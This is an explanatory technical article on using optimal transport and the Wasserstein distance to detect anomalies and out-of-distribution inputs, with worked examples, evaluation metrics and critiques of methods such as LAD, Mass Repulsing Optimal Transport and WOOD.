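# Optimal transport and the Wasserstein distance for detecting anomalies and unfamiliar inputs, in vision and beyond

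## What is the Wasserstein distance, and how is a detector judged?

The Wasserstein distance measures how different two probability distributions are. If each distribution is a heap of sand, the distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times how far it travels. The distance is part of optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that grew out of problems in engineering and logistics. Machine-learning researchers use it for many purposes, including out-of-distribution detection, which means identifying a model's inputs or outputs that do not resemble its training data.

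Such detection matters because an ordinary classifier assigns one of its known classes to every input, even an unfamiliar one. It computes a raw value for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials to give the softmax probabilities. These sum to 1 whether the image shows a truck or television static, and people usually read the largest as the model's confidence. That reading is risky because the exponential turns small changes in the logits into large changes in the probabilities. With two classes, a logit lead of 2 gives the winner 88%, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%.

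Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, found similar overconfidence in a standard classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its average confidence was 98% on its own test images, 84% on pictures of house numbers and 86% on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with other classes. Their CIFAR-100 classifier was more confident on noise (92% on average) than on its own test images (83%). Their digit classifier, however, was only 11% confident on noise, about what guessing among ten digits would yield.

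The labels a model gives unfamiliar images can be as odd as its confidence. *ImageNet*, a large photograph collection used to train many vision models, has no class for rangoli (a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns) or microscopy images. In the experiments in *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026), ImageNet models spread such images across many unrelated labels.

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. In practice, someone has to decide which departures from that distribution count. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for linked data such as transaction networks and molecules, gives the example of an input that belongs to a known class but comes from a new domain. This input is OOD if the detector is meant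 to spot new domains, but not if it is meant to spot new classes. An anomaly is a departure from whatever an application regards as normal. For example, scans from a newly added hospital might be medically normal but still OOD.

### Scores, thresholds and how researchers grade them

A detector consists of an anomaly score and a threshold. The score s(x) should be higher the less the input x resembles normal data, and the detector flags x whenever s(x) exceeds the threshold τ. The simplest score is the negative of the largest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and the score was still a baseline that was not trivial to beat five years later. It can work even when the network's confidence is unjustified,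 because the detector only needs confidence to be generally lower on unfamiliar inputs than on normal ones. For example, a network should not be 91% confident that noise is a digit, but the detector can still use that number if real digits mostly get higher confidence. Other scores use the network's features instead of its softmax probabilities. An input's features are the vector that represents it inside one of the network's layers. For text, researchers also call these vectors hidden states or embeddings.

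The threshold usually has to come from normal data alone, since nobody can collect examples of everything unfamiliar. *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) treats the procedure as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the test data come from the training distribution, and the threshold is the critical value that fixes the rate of false alarms, typically at 10%, 5% or 1%. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs gives a test at the 5% level.

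To compare scores without choosing one threshold, researchers vary the threshold τ across all its values and plot the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged. The area under that curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. With the softmax score, Hendrycks and Gimpel reached 95% at telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, and 90% at telling digits from the noise that the classifier had labelled with 91% confidence. Results on text varied more. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper prose reached only 61% on words from blogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel describe as unusually close to the training data. As Caron and colleagues point out, no test has much power when the two distributions nearly coincide, so some of that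 failure comes from the data rather than the score.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. A detector can have a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR95. Cai and colleagues generated artificial networks of 1,200 nodes in which half the test nodes came from classes absent in training. In one setting, a detector called GPN had an AUROC of 61.1%, clearly above chance, but an FPR95 of 91.6%. High classification accuracy does not ensure good detection either. In another setting, a model that classified 98.4% of the normal nodes correctly had an AUROC of only 61% with the softmax score.

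Papers disagree about which class is "positive", and this needs watching. For AUROC it makes no difference, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves the area unchanged. For FPR95 it matters a great deal:

- *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts in-distribution inputs as positive, which gives the definition above.
- *What Information Matters?* (2026) and *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) use the reverse: the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs.
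- *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD inputs positive but fixes the threshold at 95% of normal inputs. Taken literally, that would pin the false positive rate at 5% for every detector, so the figure has to mean the share of OOD inputs accepted.

The two versions can give very different results. Suppose that, of 100 unfamiliar inputs, 90 score above every normal input and 10 score below every normal input. The AUROC is then 90%. A threshold that accepts 95% of the normal inputs also accepts the 10 low scorers, so FPR95 is 10%. Catching 95 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs requires a threshold below every normal score, which flags all the normal inputs, so the reversed FPR95 is 100%.

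Neither number reflects how rare the unfamiliar inputs are. *What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when they are scarce. Suppose one input in a thousand is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs but wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. Some papers therefore also report the AUPR, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against the share of OOD inputs caught. Unlike AUROC, it changes with the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set.

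### Moving probability at the least cost

Gaspard Monge posed the transport problem in 1781, requiring all the mass at one point to go to a single destination. Leonid Kantorovich allowed the mass at a point to split among several destinations in his 1942 version, which detectors use. *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013) made an approximate form of it fast enough for machine learning. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) collects the theory and algorithms in one book.

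Let P put mass pᵢ on the point xᵢ, and let Q put mass qⱼ on the point yⱼ. A transport plan, or coupling, is a table T of non-negative numbers in which Tᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from xᵢ to yⱼ. Row i must sum to pᵢ, so that everything leaves, and column j must sum to qⱼ, so that the right amount arrives. The ground cost cᵢⱼ is the price of moving one unit of mass from xᵢ to yⱼ. A plan's total cost is the sum of Tᵢⱼcᵢⱼ over all pairs, and the optimal transport problem is to find the plan with the smallest total. (If one of the distributions is a single point, only one plan exists and there is nothing left to minimise.)

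The Wasserstein distance is this smallest total when the ground cost comes from a distance d:

W1(P, Q) = min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

W2(P, Q) = √( min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ)² )

W2 penalises moving mass over long distances more heavily than W1 does, and Peyré and Cuturi note that W1 is usually more robust to outliers and noise. Both are distances in the strict sense, meaning that they are symmetric, are zero only when P and Q are identical, and obey the triangle inequality, so going through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly.

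A small example shows what this adds to older measures. Take four positions on a line, numbered 1 to 4, and three distributions:

P = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)

Q = (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0)

R = (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5)

Turning P into Q means moving the half unit of mass at position 1 to position 3, a distance of 2, so the cost is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Turning P into R means moving the same mass to position 4, a distance of 3, so the cost is 1.5. R is therefore further from P than Q is, as we would expect from the three lists.

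| Measure | P against Q | P against R |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from P | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| W1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| W2 | 1 | 1.58 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It reflects how much mass has moved, which is half in both cases here, but not how far. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), is infinite when P has mass at a position where the other distribution has none, as happens at position 1 for both Q and R. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, but it also gives the same value for Q and R. Caron and colleagues make the same comparison when arguing for a Wasserstein test. Unfamiliar data may barely overlap with the training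 data, and a measure that is infinite in every such case cannot rank them.

The example makes W1 look easier to compute than it is in general. No mass moves left, so every admissible plan from P to Q has the same total of mass times distance, 1, and there is nothing to minimise. Moving both halves one step right gives the same total as moving one half two steps. W2 squares the distances, so the choice of plan matters. Two short steps give 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 1² = 1 before the square root, while one long step gives 0.5 × 2² = 2.

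W1 was also easy to apply here because positions on a line have an obvious distance between them, which is often not the case. If the four positions stood for the classes cat, truck, frog and ship, the distance between "1" and "4" would mean nothing, and W1 would depend on the arbitrary order of the classes. Cuturi considers the freedom to choose the ground cost the strength of transport distances, and gives the example of synonyms. A sensible ground cost assigns a low cost to moving mass between them, while total variation treats them as unrelated. But this freedom also means that a Wasserstein score is only as meaningful as the chosen ground cost.

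### Shortcuts, a bound and an approximation

On a line, nobody needs to search over plans. Write F for the running total of a distribution, that is, the mass at or below each position. Then W1 is the area between the two running totals:

W1(P, Q) = ∫ |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)| dx

For P the running totals are 0.5, 1, 1, 1; for Q they are 0, 0.5, 1, 1; for R they are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. The gaps between P and Q are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. The gaps between P and R are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 1.5. The calculation is simpler for two samples of equal size, where the distance can be found by sorting both, pairing their values in order and averaging the absolute differences.

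If the cost is 0 for staying put and 1 for any move, the distance moved no longer matters. The total cost is then the amount of mass that has to move, which is the total variation distance. In the example it is 0.5 for both Q and R. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) correctly gives this distance as half the summed absolute difference; Peyré and Cuturi leave out the half in their version for probability vectors. A "Wasserstein score" in a detection paper that uses this cost is therefore total variation under another name. Guerreiro and colleagues say that one of the scores they test is of this kind.

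W1 also has a second definition, its dual form, in which no mass moves at all:

W1(P, Q) = max over f of ( Σᵢ f(xᵢ) pᵢ − Σⱼ f(yⱼ) qⱼ ), where |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y

Here f is any function whose value changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. The formula gives the largest possible gap between the average of f under P and its average under Q. In the example, f(x) = −x achieves this. The mean position is 1.5 under P, 2.5 under Q and 3 under R, so the gaps are 1 and 1.5, the same values as before. Any transport plan gives an upper bound on W1 and any permitted f gives a lower bound, so the matching values prove that both the plans and f are optimal. The dual form also makes W1 trainable, since a neural network with suitable limits on its weights can serve as f.

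Away from the line, the exact problem is a linear program, and solving it is slow for large distributions. Cuturi's remedy was to solve a smoothed problem instead:

min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ − ε H(T)

H(T) is the entropy of the plan, −Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ (log Tᵢⱼ − 1), which is larger the more evenly the plan spreads its mass, and ε sets how much the spreading counts. The solution always has the form Tᵢⱼ = uᵢ Kᵢⱼ vⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = exp(−cᵢⱼ/ε), so only the two vectors u and v remain to find. The Sinkhorn algorithm starts with every entry of v equal to 1 and repeats two updates, dividing entry by entry:

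u ← p / (K v)

v ← q / (Kᵀ u)

Updating u makes the rows of the plan sum to p. Updating v then makes the columns sum to q but slightly changes the row sums, so the two updates are repeated until both conditions hold. Each update is a matrix multiplication and a division, which graphics processors do very quickly.

Smoothing raises the transport cost, as the squared-distance problem from P to Q shows. The exact plan moves each half one step, for a transport cost of 1. With ε = 1, the Sinkhorn plan moves about 0.37 from position 1 to 2 and 0.37 from 2 to 3, sends 0.13 from 1 to 3, and leaves 0.13 at position 2, for a transport cost of 1.27. With ε = 0.25, the transport cost falls to 1.02. If ε is much smaller, entries of K can become too small for the computer to store, and the updates then divide by zero. Working with logarithms avoids most of this.

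Some of the discrepancy is harmless. Cuturi found that even light smoothing made the distances between handwritten digits about 10% larger than the exact ones, yet the smoothed distances classified the digits better. But smoothing makes low anomaly scores harder to interpret. With squared distances and ε = 1, the smoothed cost of moving P onto itself is 0.27 rather than zero, so a score of 0.27 can mean a perfect match. Scores from papers that use different values of ε are also not comparable.

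## How can a distance between distributions score a single input?

The Wasserstein distance compares distributions, but a detector often has to judge one input at a time. The obvious solution is to treat the input x as a distribution δₓ with all its mass on one point, and to measure the distance from δₓ to the training data P. But with only one possible transport plan, W1 is simply the average distance from x to the training data:

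W1(δₓ, P) = Σᵢ pᵢ d(x, xᵢ)

That average is a poor anomaly score. Suppose half the training data lie at −1 and half at +1. Under mean squared distance (the square of W2), the point 0 scores 1, because all the data are one unit away. The training point +1 scores (0² + 2²)/2 = 2, so the anomaly at 0 looks more normal than the training data. W1 is hardly better, since it gives every point from −1 to +1 a score of 1.

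With squared distances, the score equals the squared distance from x to the mean of the training data, plus a constant. Inputs near the mean therefore get the lowest scores, even if no normal input looks like the mean.

Researchers work around this problem in five main ways. In the table, Tᵢⱼ is the mass the plan moves from input i to training point j, and pᵢ is the mass of input i.

| What changes | Anomaly score | What has to be true |
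|---|---|---|
| Represent the input as a distribution μ | W(μ, reference) | Whatever is abnormal about the input shows up in μ |
| Transport a batch of inputs | Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ / pᵢ | The normal inputs in the batch have about the same mix as the training data |
| Use the function f from the dual form | −f(x) | The data used as stand-ins for anomalies resemble real ones |
| Use only the nearest normal examples | Average of d(x, xⱼ) over the k nearest xⱼ | Normal inputs have close neighbours in the training data |
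| Penalise points for keeping their own mass | Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ c̃ᵢⱼ / pᵢ, with an altered cost c̃ | Anomalies lie in sparse regions |

### Adding mass: richer inputs and batches

Many inputs can be represented as distributions. For example, *WOOD* (2021) uses a classifier's softmax probabilities, and a translation model's attention weights form a distribution over the source tokens. *On anomaly detection in particle accelerators*, an MIT thesis, represents a proton collision as a distribution of energy on the surface of a cylinder. The choice of distribution limits what a detector can find. If a classifier gives an unfamiliar image the same probabilities as an ordinary cat photo, no distance between probability vectors can separate the two.

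In one experiment, Caron and colleagues scored images this way by comparing each softmax vector with the uniform distribution. The classifier was trained on handwritten digits, and half the test images showed clothing. The Wasserstein score had an AUROC of 85.3%, compared with 79.9% for the largest softmax probability. But the entropy of the softmax vector, which doesn't use optimal transport, reached 84.8%.

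The detector can also keep the input as a single point and transport it together with others. For example, a batch might have one input at each of −1, 0 and +1, with the same training data as before. The optimal plan leaves the outer two inputs where they are and splits the middle one between −1 and +1. The transport costs per unit of mass are then 0, 1 and 0, so the anomaly at 0 now has the highest score. Prototype-based optimal transport, a method for image classifiers, applies this idea with a few representative points in place of the full training data.

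The drawback is that every training point must receive its full mass, whatever the batch contains. If a batch consists of two inputs at +1, half its mass must still move to −1. The average cost is then 1, the same as for the anomaly in the previous example, although both inputs are normal. *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances* (2021) relaxes this requirement by matching the batch to only part of the reference data. The resulting plan can detect a shift in a dataset and trace it to individual inputs.

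In *Calibrating Tabular Anomaly Detection via Optimal Transport*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) add the test input to 20 random normal training examples. They transport the 21 points to five cluster centres of equal mass and add the total transport cost to an existing detector's score. Across 34 tabular datasets, this raised the average AUROC of each of the seven detectors they tried by 0.8 to 5.1 percentage points. The best detector gained the least and improved on only 18 of the 34 datasets.

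Their theoretical explanation is weaker than these results. They correctly argue that the total cost must be at least 1/21 of the test input's distance to its nearest centre, because the input holds 1/21 of the mass. But their proof that anomalies cost more on average also needs an upper bound, for which they use the average distance from all 21 points to their nearest centres. This average is another lower bound, because sending every point to its nearest centre may not give all centres equal mass, as the transport requires. If all 21 points sat on one centre, the average would be zero, but the true cost would be positive because four fifths of the mass would have to move to the other centres.

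Even if the proof held, it would require anomalies to be, on average, more than 21 times as far from their nearest centre as normal points are. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the plain distance to the nearest centre only requires anomalies to be further away than normal points. They argue for transport because it takes all the centres into account. It also beat the plain distance in their experiments, although they call the plain distance competitive.

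### Why a whole dataset is easier to judge

When the goal is to tell whether a whole batch is unfamiliar, rather than which of its inputs are, the point-mass problem shrinks as the batch grows. In the example with training data at −1 and +1, a single normal input at +1 and a single anomaly at 0 both have a W1 distance of 1 from the training data. But a hundred normal inputs would split almost evenly between −1 and +1, so their distance would average about 0.08, while a hundred inputs at 0 would still be at a distance of 1.

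Caron and colleagues turn this into a hypothesis test. For m test inputs, the test statistic is

√m · W(P, Q)

where P is a model of the training data and Q is the distribution of the test data, which the test estimates from the m inputs. The test flags the batch if the statistic exceeds the critical value. Three results describe its power, which is the chance that it flags a batch that really is unfamiliar:

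- If √m · W(P, Q) grows without limit, the power approaches 1. This happens whenever the distance between P and Q is fixed and above zero, however small it is.
- If √m · W(P, Q) shrinks to zero, the power is no higher than the rate of false alarms, so the test is useless.
- If it settles at a value in between, so does the power.

Under this rule, a batch four times as large can reveal a shift half the size, but the rule is optimistic for images or text embeddings. Even a sample of m normal inputs lies some distance from the distribution it came from, and in d dimensions (for d above 2) this distance can shrink as slowly as m to the power −1/d. Data with hundreds of dimensions would need enormous batches unless the detector first reduces each input to a few features.

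In their experiment on batches, Caron and colleagues reduced the dimensions of the data before comparing distributions. They generated 500 training points with 100 features each from two hidden factors, estimated the factors with a statistical model, and compared batches by the distributions of the two estimated factors. Half of the 100 test batches came from a shifted distribution. As the shift grew, AUROC rose to about 95% with the Wasserstein distance, and also with the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences. The experiment is therefore better evidence for testing in batches than for using the Wasserstein distance.

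A batch test also works only when a large part of the batch is unfamiliar. If only a share δ of the test distribution is unfamiliar, W1 is δ times what it would be if all of it were. In the example, one anomaly at 0 among a hundred inputs contributes about 0.01 to W1, far less than the 0.08 that arises by chance.

### Lipschitz discriminators

The dual form of W1 can score a single input because its function f has a value at every point. If the dual form compares normal data with anomalies, f is higher on average for the normal data, so −f(x) can serve as an anomaly score. (These detectors are named after the Lipschitz limit on how fast f can change.) However, real anomalies are usually not available for training.

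One idea was to score inputs with the critic from a Wasserstein GAN, in which a generator network produces fake data and a critic network approximates f between real and fake data. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) trained such a GAN on the handwritten digits 1 to 9, but the critic failed to separate the unseen digit 0 from the others. According to *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection* (2020), an ideal critic gives low values to generated samples far from the training data. But a good generator produces few such samples, so its critic may learn little about anomalies.

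*Fixing Bias in Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detection with Lipschitz Discriminators* (2019) dispenses with the generator. Its method, the Lipschitz Anomaly Discriminator (LAD), trains a network f to tell normal data from corrupted copies of them. For images, the corruption consists of shuffling patches of 4 × 4 pixels. Training maximises

E_normal[f(x)] − E_corrupted[f(x)] − 10 · E[(‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)²]

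where E is an average and ∇f is the gradient of f. The last average is over points on straight lines between normal and corrupted examples. It encourages a slope of 1 there, which approximates the Lipschitz limit but does not enforce it.

The paper proves that the ideal f satisfies f(y) ≤ C − (distance from y to the normal data), where C is the highest value of f on the normal data. An anomaly that is further from the normal data than any two normal points are from each other therefore has a lower f than every normal point, meaning it is scored as more abnormal. However, the proof covers only points that the anomaly distribution used in training can produce.

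In the example with data at −1 and +1, suppose all the corrupted data lie at 0. The function f(x) = |x| is then optimal, and it correctly makes 0 more anomalous than −1 or +1. But it also gives the point 5 a value of 5, which would make it more normal than any of the training data. Another function, 1 minus the distance to the nearer of −1 and +1, is also optimal and gives the point 5 a value of −3. Since the objective doesn't determine which of these functions is learned, the corrupted data have to cover the places where anomalies might appear.

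LAD's main claimed advantage was its tolerance of unnoticed anomalies in the training data. In the ideal case, a fraction γ of the "normal" data comes from the same distribution as the corrupted data. The difference between the two averages of f is then multiplied by 1 − γ for every f, so the best f stays the same. Real contamination rarely matches the artificial corruption this closely, so the experiments are more informative than this argument.

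In the main experiment, one digit counted as normal and the other nine as anomalies, and some images of those nine also contaminated the training set. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over the ten choices of normal digit and three training runs. The autoencoder is a network that compresses and reconstructs each image, and its anomaly score is the reconstruction error. The local outlier factor compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours.

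| Detector | No contamination | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 94.0 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 90.1 |
| Autoencoder | 96.5 | 92.5 | 86.8 | 83.2 |
| LAD and autoencoder combined | 98.1 | 96.5 | 93.6 | 91.2 |
| Local outlier factor | 97.3 | 95.8 | 78.9 | 70.9 |

On clean data LAD was worse than the autoencoder, but at 10% contamination it lost only 4 points while the autoencoder lost 13. An all-black image is close to the average of all digit images, so it resembles the point 0 in the example. LAD, trained on images of the digit zero, scored the black image as more anomalous than every zero in the test set. The autoencoder reconstructed it easily and scored it as more anomalous than only about 7% of them.

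On CIFAR-10, LAD alone averaged 56.5%, the second-lowest of the twelve results compared, and its 41.1% on birds was worse than guessing. Combining LAD with an autoencoder gave the best result, 63.5%. Shuffled patches are perhaps a reasonable stand-in for a wrong digit, but they hardly resemble a photograph of a different object.

The last test used laboratory values from 1.3 million clinic visits by HIV-positive veterans. Visits with very high creatinine, a sign of kidney disease, counted as anomalies. LAD still detected them when they made up 3% of the training data, whereas 0.3% was enough to harm the autoencoders. This is useful for medical data, which are hard to clean, although a threshold on creatinine would have found every anomaly, since the anomalies were defined by their creatinine level.

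Later work has made the scores easier to interpret. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) builds the Lipschitz limit into the network and trains it to approximate the signed distance to the boundary of the normal data. To disguise an anomaly, an attacker then has to change the input by at least as much as the score needs to change, so extreme anomalies are the hardest to disguise.

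In particle physics, *Revealing irregularities through distributional discrepancies in latent space via Stein-witness estimation* (2026) also turns a function trained to separate two datasets into a score for each event. The score is based on a different discrepancy, named after the statistician Charles Stein, and combines the function's value, its squared gradient, and a third quantity called the Stein response. The method ranks each of these quantities against simulated background events of similar mass.

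### Nearest neighbours and Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport

Measuring the distance to only the k nearest training examples fixes the problem in the original example. With k = 1, the point 0 scores 1 and the point +1 scores 0. This is also a kind of partial transport, since it moves the input's mass onto the training data over the shortest total distance possible when no example may receive more than 1/k of it. If the inputs are themselves distributions, each of the k distances can be a Wasserstein distance, as in the Wass-to-Data score that Guerreiro and colleagues use for translations.

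Montesuma, El Habazi and Ngolè Mboula (2025), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport*, start from a single unlabelled dataset that may contain anomalies, and transport it to itself. Ordinarily this is pointless, because every point keeps its own mass at no cost. They therefore change the ground cost. Let N(x) be an exclusion zone that contains the k points nearest to x, including x itself:

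c̃(x, y) = c(x, y) if y is outside N(x)

c̃(x, y) = the largest c(x, z) over all z in N(x), if y is inside N(x)

Here c is normally the squared distance. A point's effort is the average altered cost of moving its mass, Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ c̃ᵢⱼ / pᵢ. Effort is low for points in crowded regions, whose mass can move just beyond the zone, and high for isolated points, whose mass has to move far. The method then converts each effort into a score between 0 and 1 based on its place in the distribution of all efforts. Solving a transport problem for every new input would be slow, so a regression model learns to predict the score from the input's features.

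Without smoothing, this effort is the same as a nearest-neighbour distance, although Montesuma and colleagues contrast the two. Sending mass anywhere inside the zone takes the same effort as sending it to the zone's furthest member, and sending it outside takes at least that much. No destination therefore takes less effort than keeping the mass in place. If every point keeps its mass, the plan is valid and optimal, and each point's effort is the squared distance to the furthest of its k nearest points. Such distances have served as anomaly scores since at least 2000. Only a smoothed plan, which spreads some mass beyond the zone, gives different scores, and in the paper's tests less smoothing generally worked better.

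Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport averaged an AUROC of 77.4% on 47 real-world datasets from AdBench, a standard anomaly detection benchmark, compared with 76.4% for isolation forest (which measures how few random splits it takes to isolate a point) and 73.6% for nearest neighbours. It beat nearest neighbours on 28 datasets, but half of its average lead over nearest neighbours came from one dataset of web traffic, where it scored 99.3% and nearest neighbours scored 9.4%. That gap may well come from different values of k, because members of a tight cluster of anomalies look normal until k exceeds the size of the cluster.

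The preprint's results for some of the other baselines are unreliable. One diffusion-based detector has a reported AUROC of 100.06% on one dataset, which is impossible, and on most datasets the scores of the four diffusion-based detectors are exactly one percentage point apart. Independent measurements would not produce that pattern, so the comparison with those four is weak evidence. Montesuma and colleagues later published the method in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

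They also tested it on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 34 sensors and 28 kinds of fault. The inputs were the mean and standard deviation of each sensor over 20-hour windows. Each of the plant's six operating modes had 3,840 windows, including 840 from faulty runs. The method tied for first with one of the diffusion-based detectors. It also beat a transport cost borrowed from electrostatics that decreases with distance. With that cost, anomalies in a toy example had lower efforts than normal points, so a detector had to reverse the score.

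The method has to store a cost for every pair of points, so Montesuma and colleagues limited each dataset to 20,000 points, which makes 400 million pairs. The method performed poorly on five text datasets from AdBench. The researchers attribute this to the data's high dimension, which makes transport distances hard to estimate.

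## What do Wasserstein scores on a classifier's outputs measure?

A classifier's softmax probabilities are already a distribution, so a detector can put them straight into a Wasserstein distance. The result depends on what the detector compares them with, and on the ground cost between classes. *WOOD*, short for Wasserstein-based out-of-distribution detection, compares them with the class labels. The label of class k becomes a one-hot vector yᵏ, with a 1 at position k and 0 everywhere else. The anomaly score is the distance from the softmax vector p(x) to the nearest label:

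s(x) = min over k of W(p(x), yᵏ)

The score measures how far a prediction is from the nearest label, so it is near 0 when the prediction is confident and high when the probability is spread across many classes.

The method also trains the classifier with this score in mind. Alongside N_in labelled normal images, it uses N_out auxiliary outliers, which are unlabelled images from outside the known classes, and minimises

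L = −(1/N_in) Σ log p_y(x) − (β/N_out) Σ s(x)

The first sum is the usual cross-entropy loss over the normal images, where p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class. The second sum is over the outliers and rewards the network for keeping them far from every label. In the experiments, β was 0.1, and each training batch held 50 normal images and 10 outliers.

### One-hot labels leave only one transport plan

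All the mass of yᵏ sits on class k, so the only possible plan moves everything there, as the appendix of *WOOD* notes. If Mᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit of mass from class i to class j, the distance is simply

W(p, yᵏ) = Σᵢ pᵢ Mᵢₖ

The method comes with two choices of M. The "binary" matrix charges 0 for mass that stays in its class and 1 for any move. The distance to label k is then 1 − pₖ, and the nearest label is the most probable class:

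s(x) = 1 − max over k of pₖ

This score equals the softmax score of Hendrycks and Gimpel plus a constant. The two scores rank inputs in the same order, so they have the same AUROC and the same FPR95 on any given network.

The "dynamic" matrix changes with the input. For label k, it sets Mᵢⱼ = 1 − pᵢ if j = k, and Mᵢⱼ = pᵢ otherwise. Only column k matters, because all the mass goes there, and the score is the same for every k:

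s(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

This quantity is the Gini impurity, the probability that two classes drawn independently from p differ. The cost of moving mass out of a class depends on the class's probability, not on what the class depicts. Even mass that stays in class k has a cost of 1 − pₖ. According to the paper, this matrix does not give a true distance.

For the prediction p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the binary matrix gives distances of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 to the three labels, and the score is the smallest of these, 0.3. With the dynamic matrix, the score is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46. Both scores are 0 for a one-hot prediction and reach their maximum, 1 − 1/K for K classes, when all classes are equally probable.

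With two classes, the binary and dynamic scores rank inputs the same way, but with three or more they can disagree. For example, the probability vector (0.65, 0.175, 0.175) has a lower binary score than (0.6, 0.4, 0), at 0.35 against 0.40, but a higher dynamic score, at 0.52 against 0.48. The dynamic score behaves more like entropy, which also depends on all the probabilities. This difference can matter, since entropy performed clearly better than the largest probability in Caron and colleagues' experiment.

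Both scores can be computed with the formulas above, without a transport solver. *WOOD* instead computes them with the Sinkhorn algorithm, and recommends the dynamic matrix when there are many classes because it was about nine times faster (0.0035 seconds against 0.0307). The dynamic matrix loses that advantage when the formulas are used.

A cost that varies more between pairs of classes could make the score more informative, even with a single transport plan. Suppose moving mass between cat and dog costs 0.2 and moving it between either animal and truck costs 1. An image that the network splits evenly between cat and dog then scores 0.1, while one split evenly between cat and truck scores 0.5. The largest probability is 0.5 for both images, so it cannot distinguish them. This might well help with unfamiliar images, since ImageNet models tend to spread their probability over unrelated labels,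 but neither of the two cost matrices takes into account which classes are similar.

### The gain comes from training on outliers

If the binary score is the old confidence baseline, any improvement from it has to come from the network that produces the probabilities. Training on auxiliary outliers was not new either. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced it in 2019 under the name outlier exposure. For each outlier, their loss adds a multiple of

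−(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ

which is smallest when all classes are equally probable. Both methods therefore train the network to be undecided about outliers. *WOOD* criticises earlier retraining methods for forcing all outliers into one class, but outlier exposure has no outlier class, so the criticism does not apply to it.

The two losses do differ in how steeply they change with the network's top logit. Suppose a ten-class network gives an outlier a top probability of 0.99. Under outlier exposure, the slope of the loss with respect to the top logit is 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89. The slope of the binary score is only 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, before multiplication by β. At a top probability of 0.5, the slopes are 0.4 and 0.25. The Wasserstein term therefore has the smallest slope on the outliers for which the network is most overconfident. This may matter little if training includes outliers from the start,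 before the network's predictions become confident.

The experiments used DenseNet, a convolutional image classifier, and two baselines. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before taking the largest softmax probability. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of the features. The table gives AUROC in per cent. SVHN contains the house numbers, FashionMNIST contains clothing, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

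| Normal data | Unfamiliar data | ODIN | Mahalanobis | WOOD, binary | WOOD, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | FashionMNIST | 74.1 | >99.99 | >99.99 | >99.99 |
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 89.1 | 96.9 | >99.99 | >99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.2 | 93.4 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 99.1 | 93.4 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
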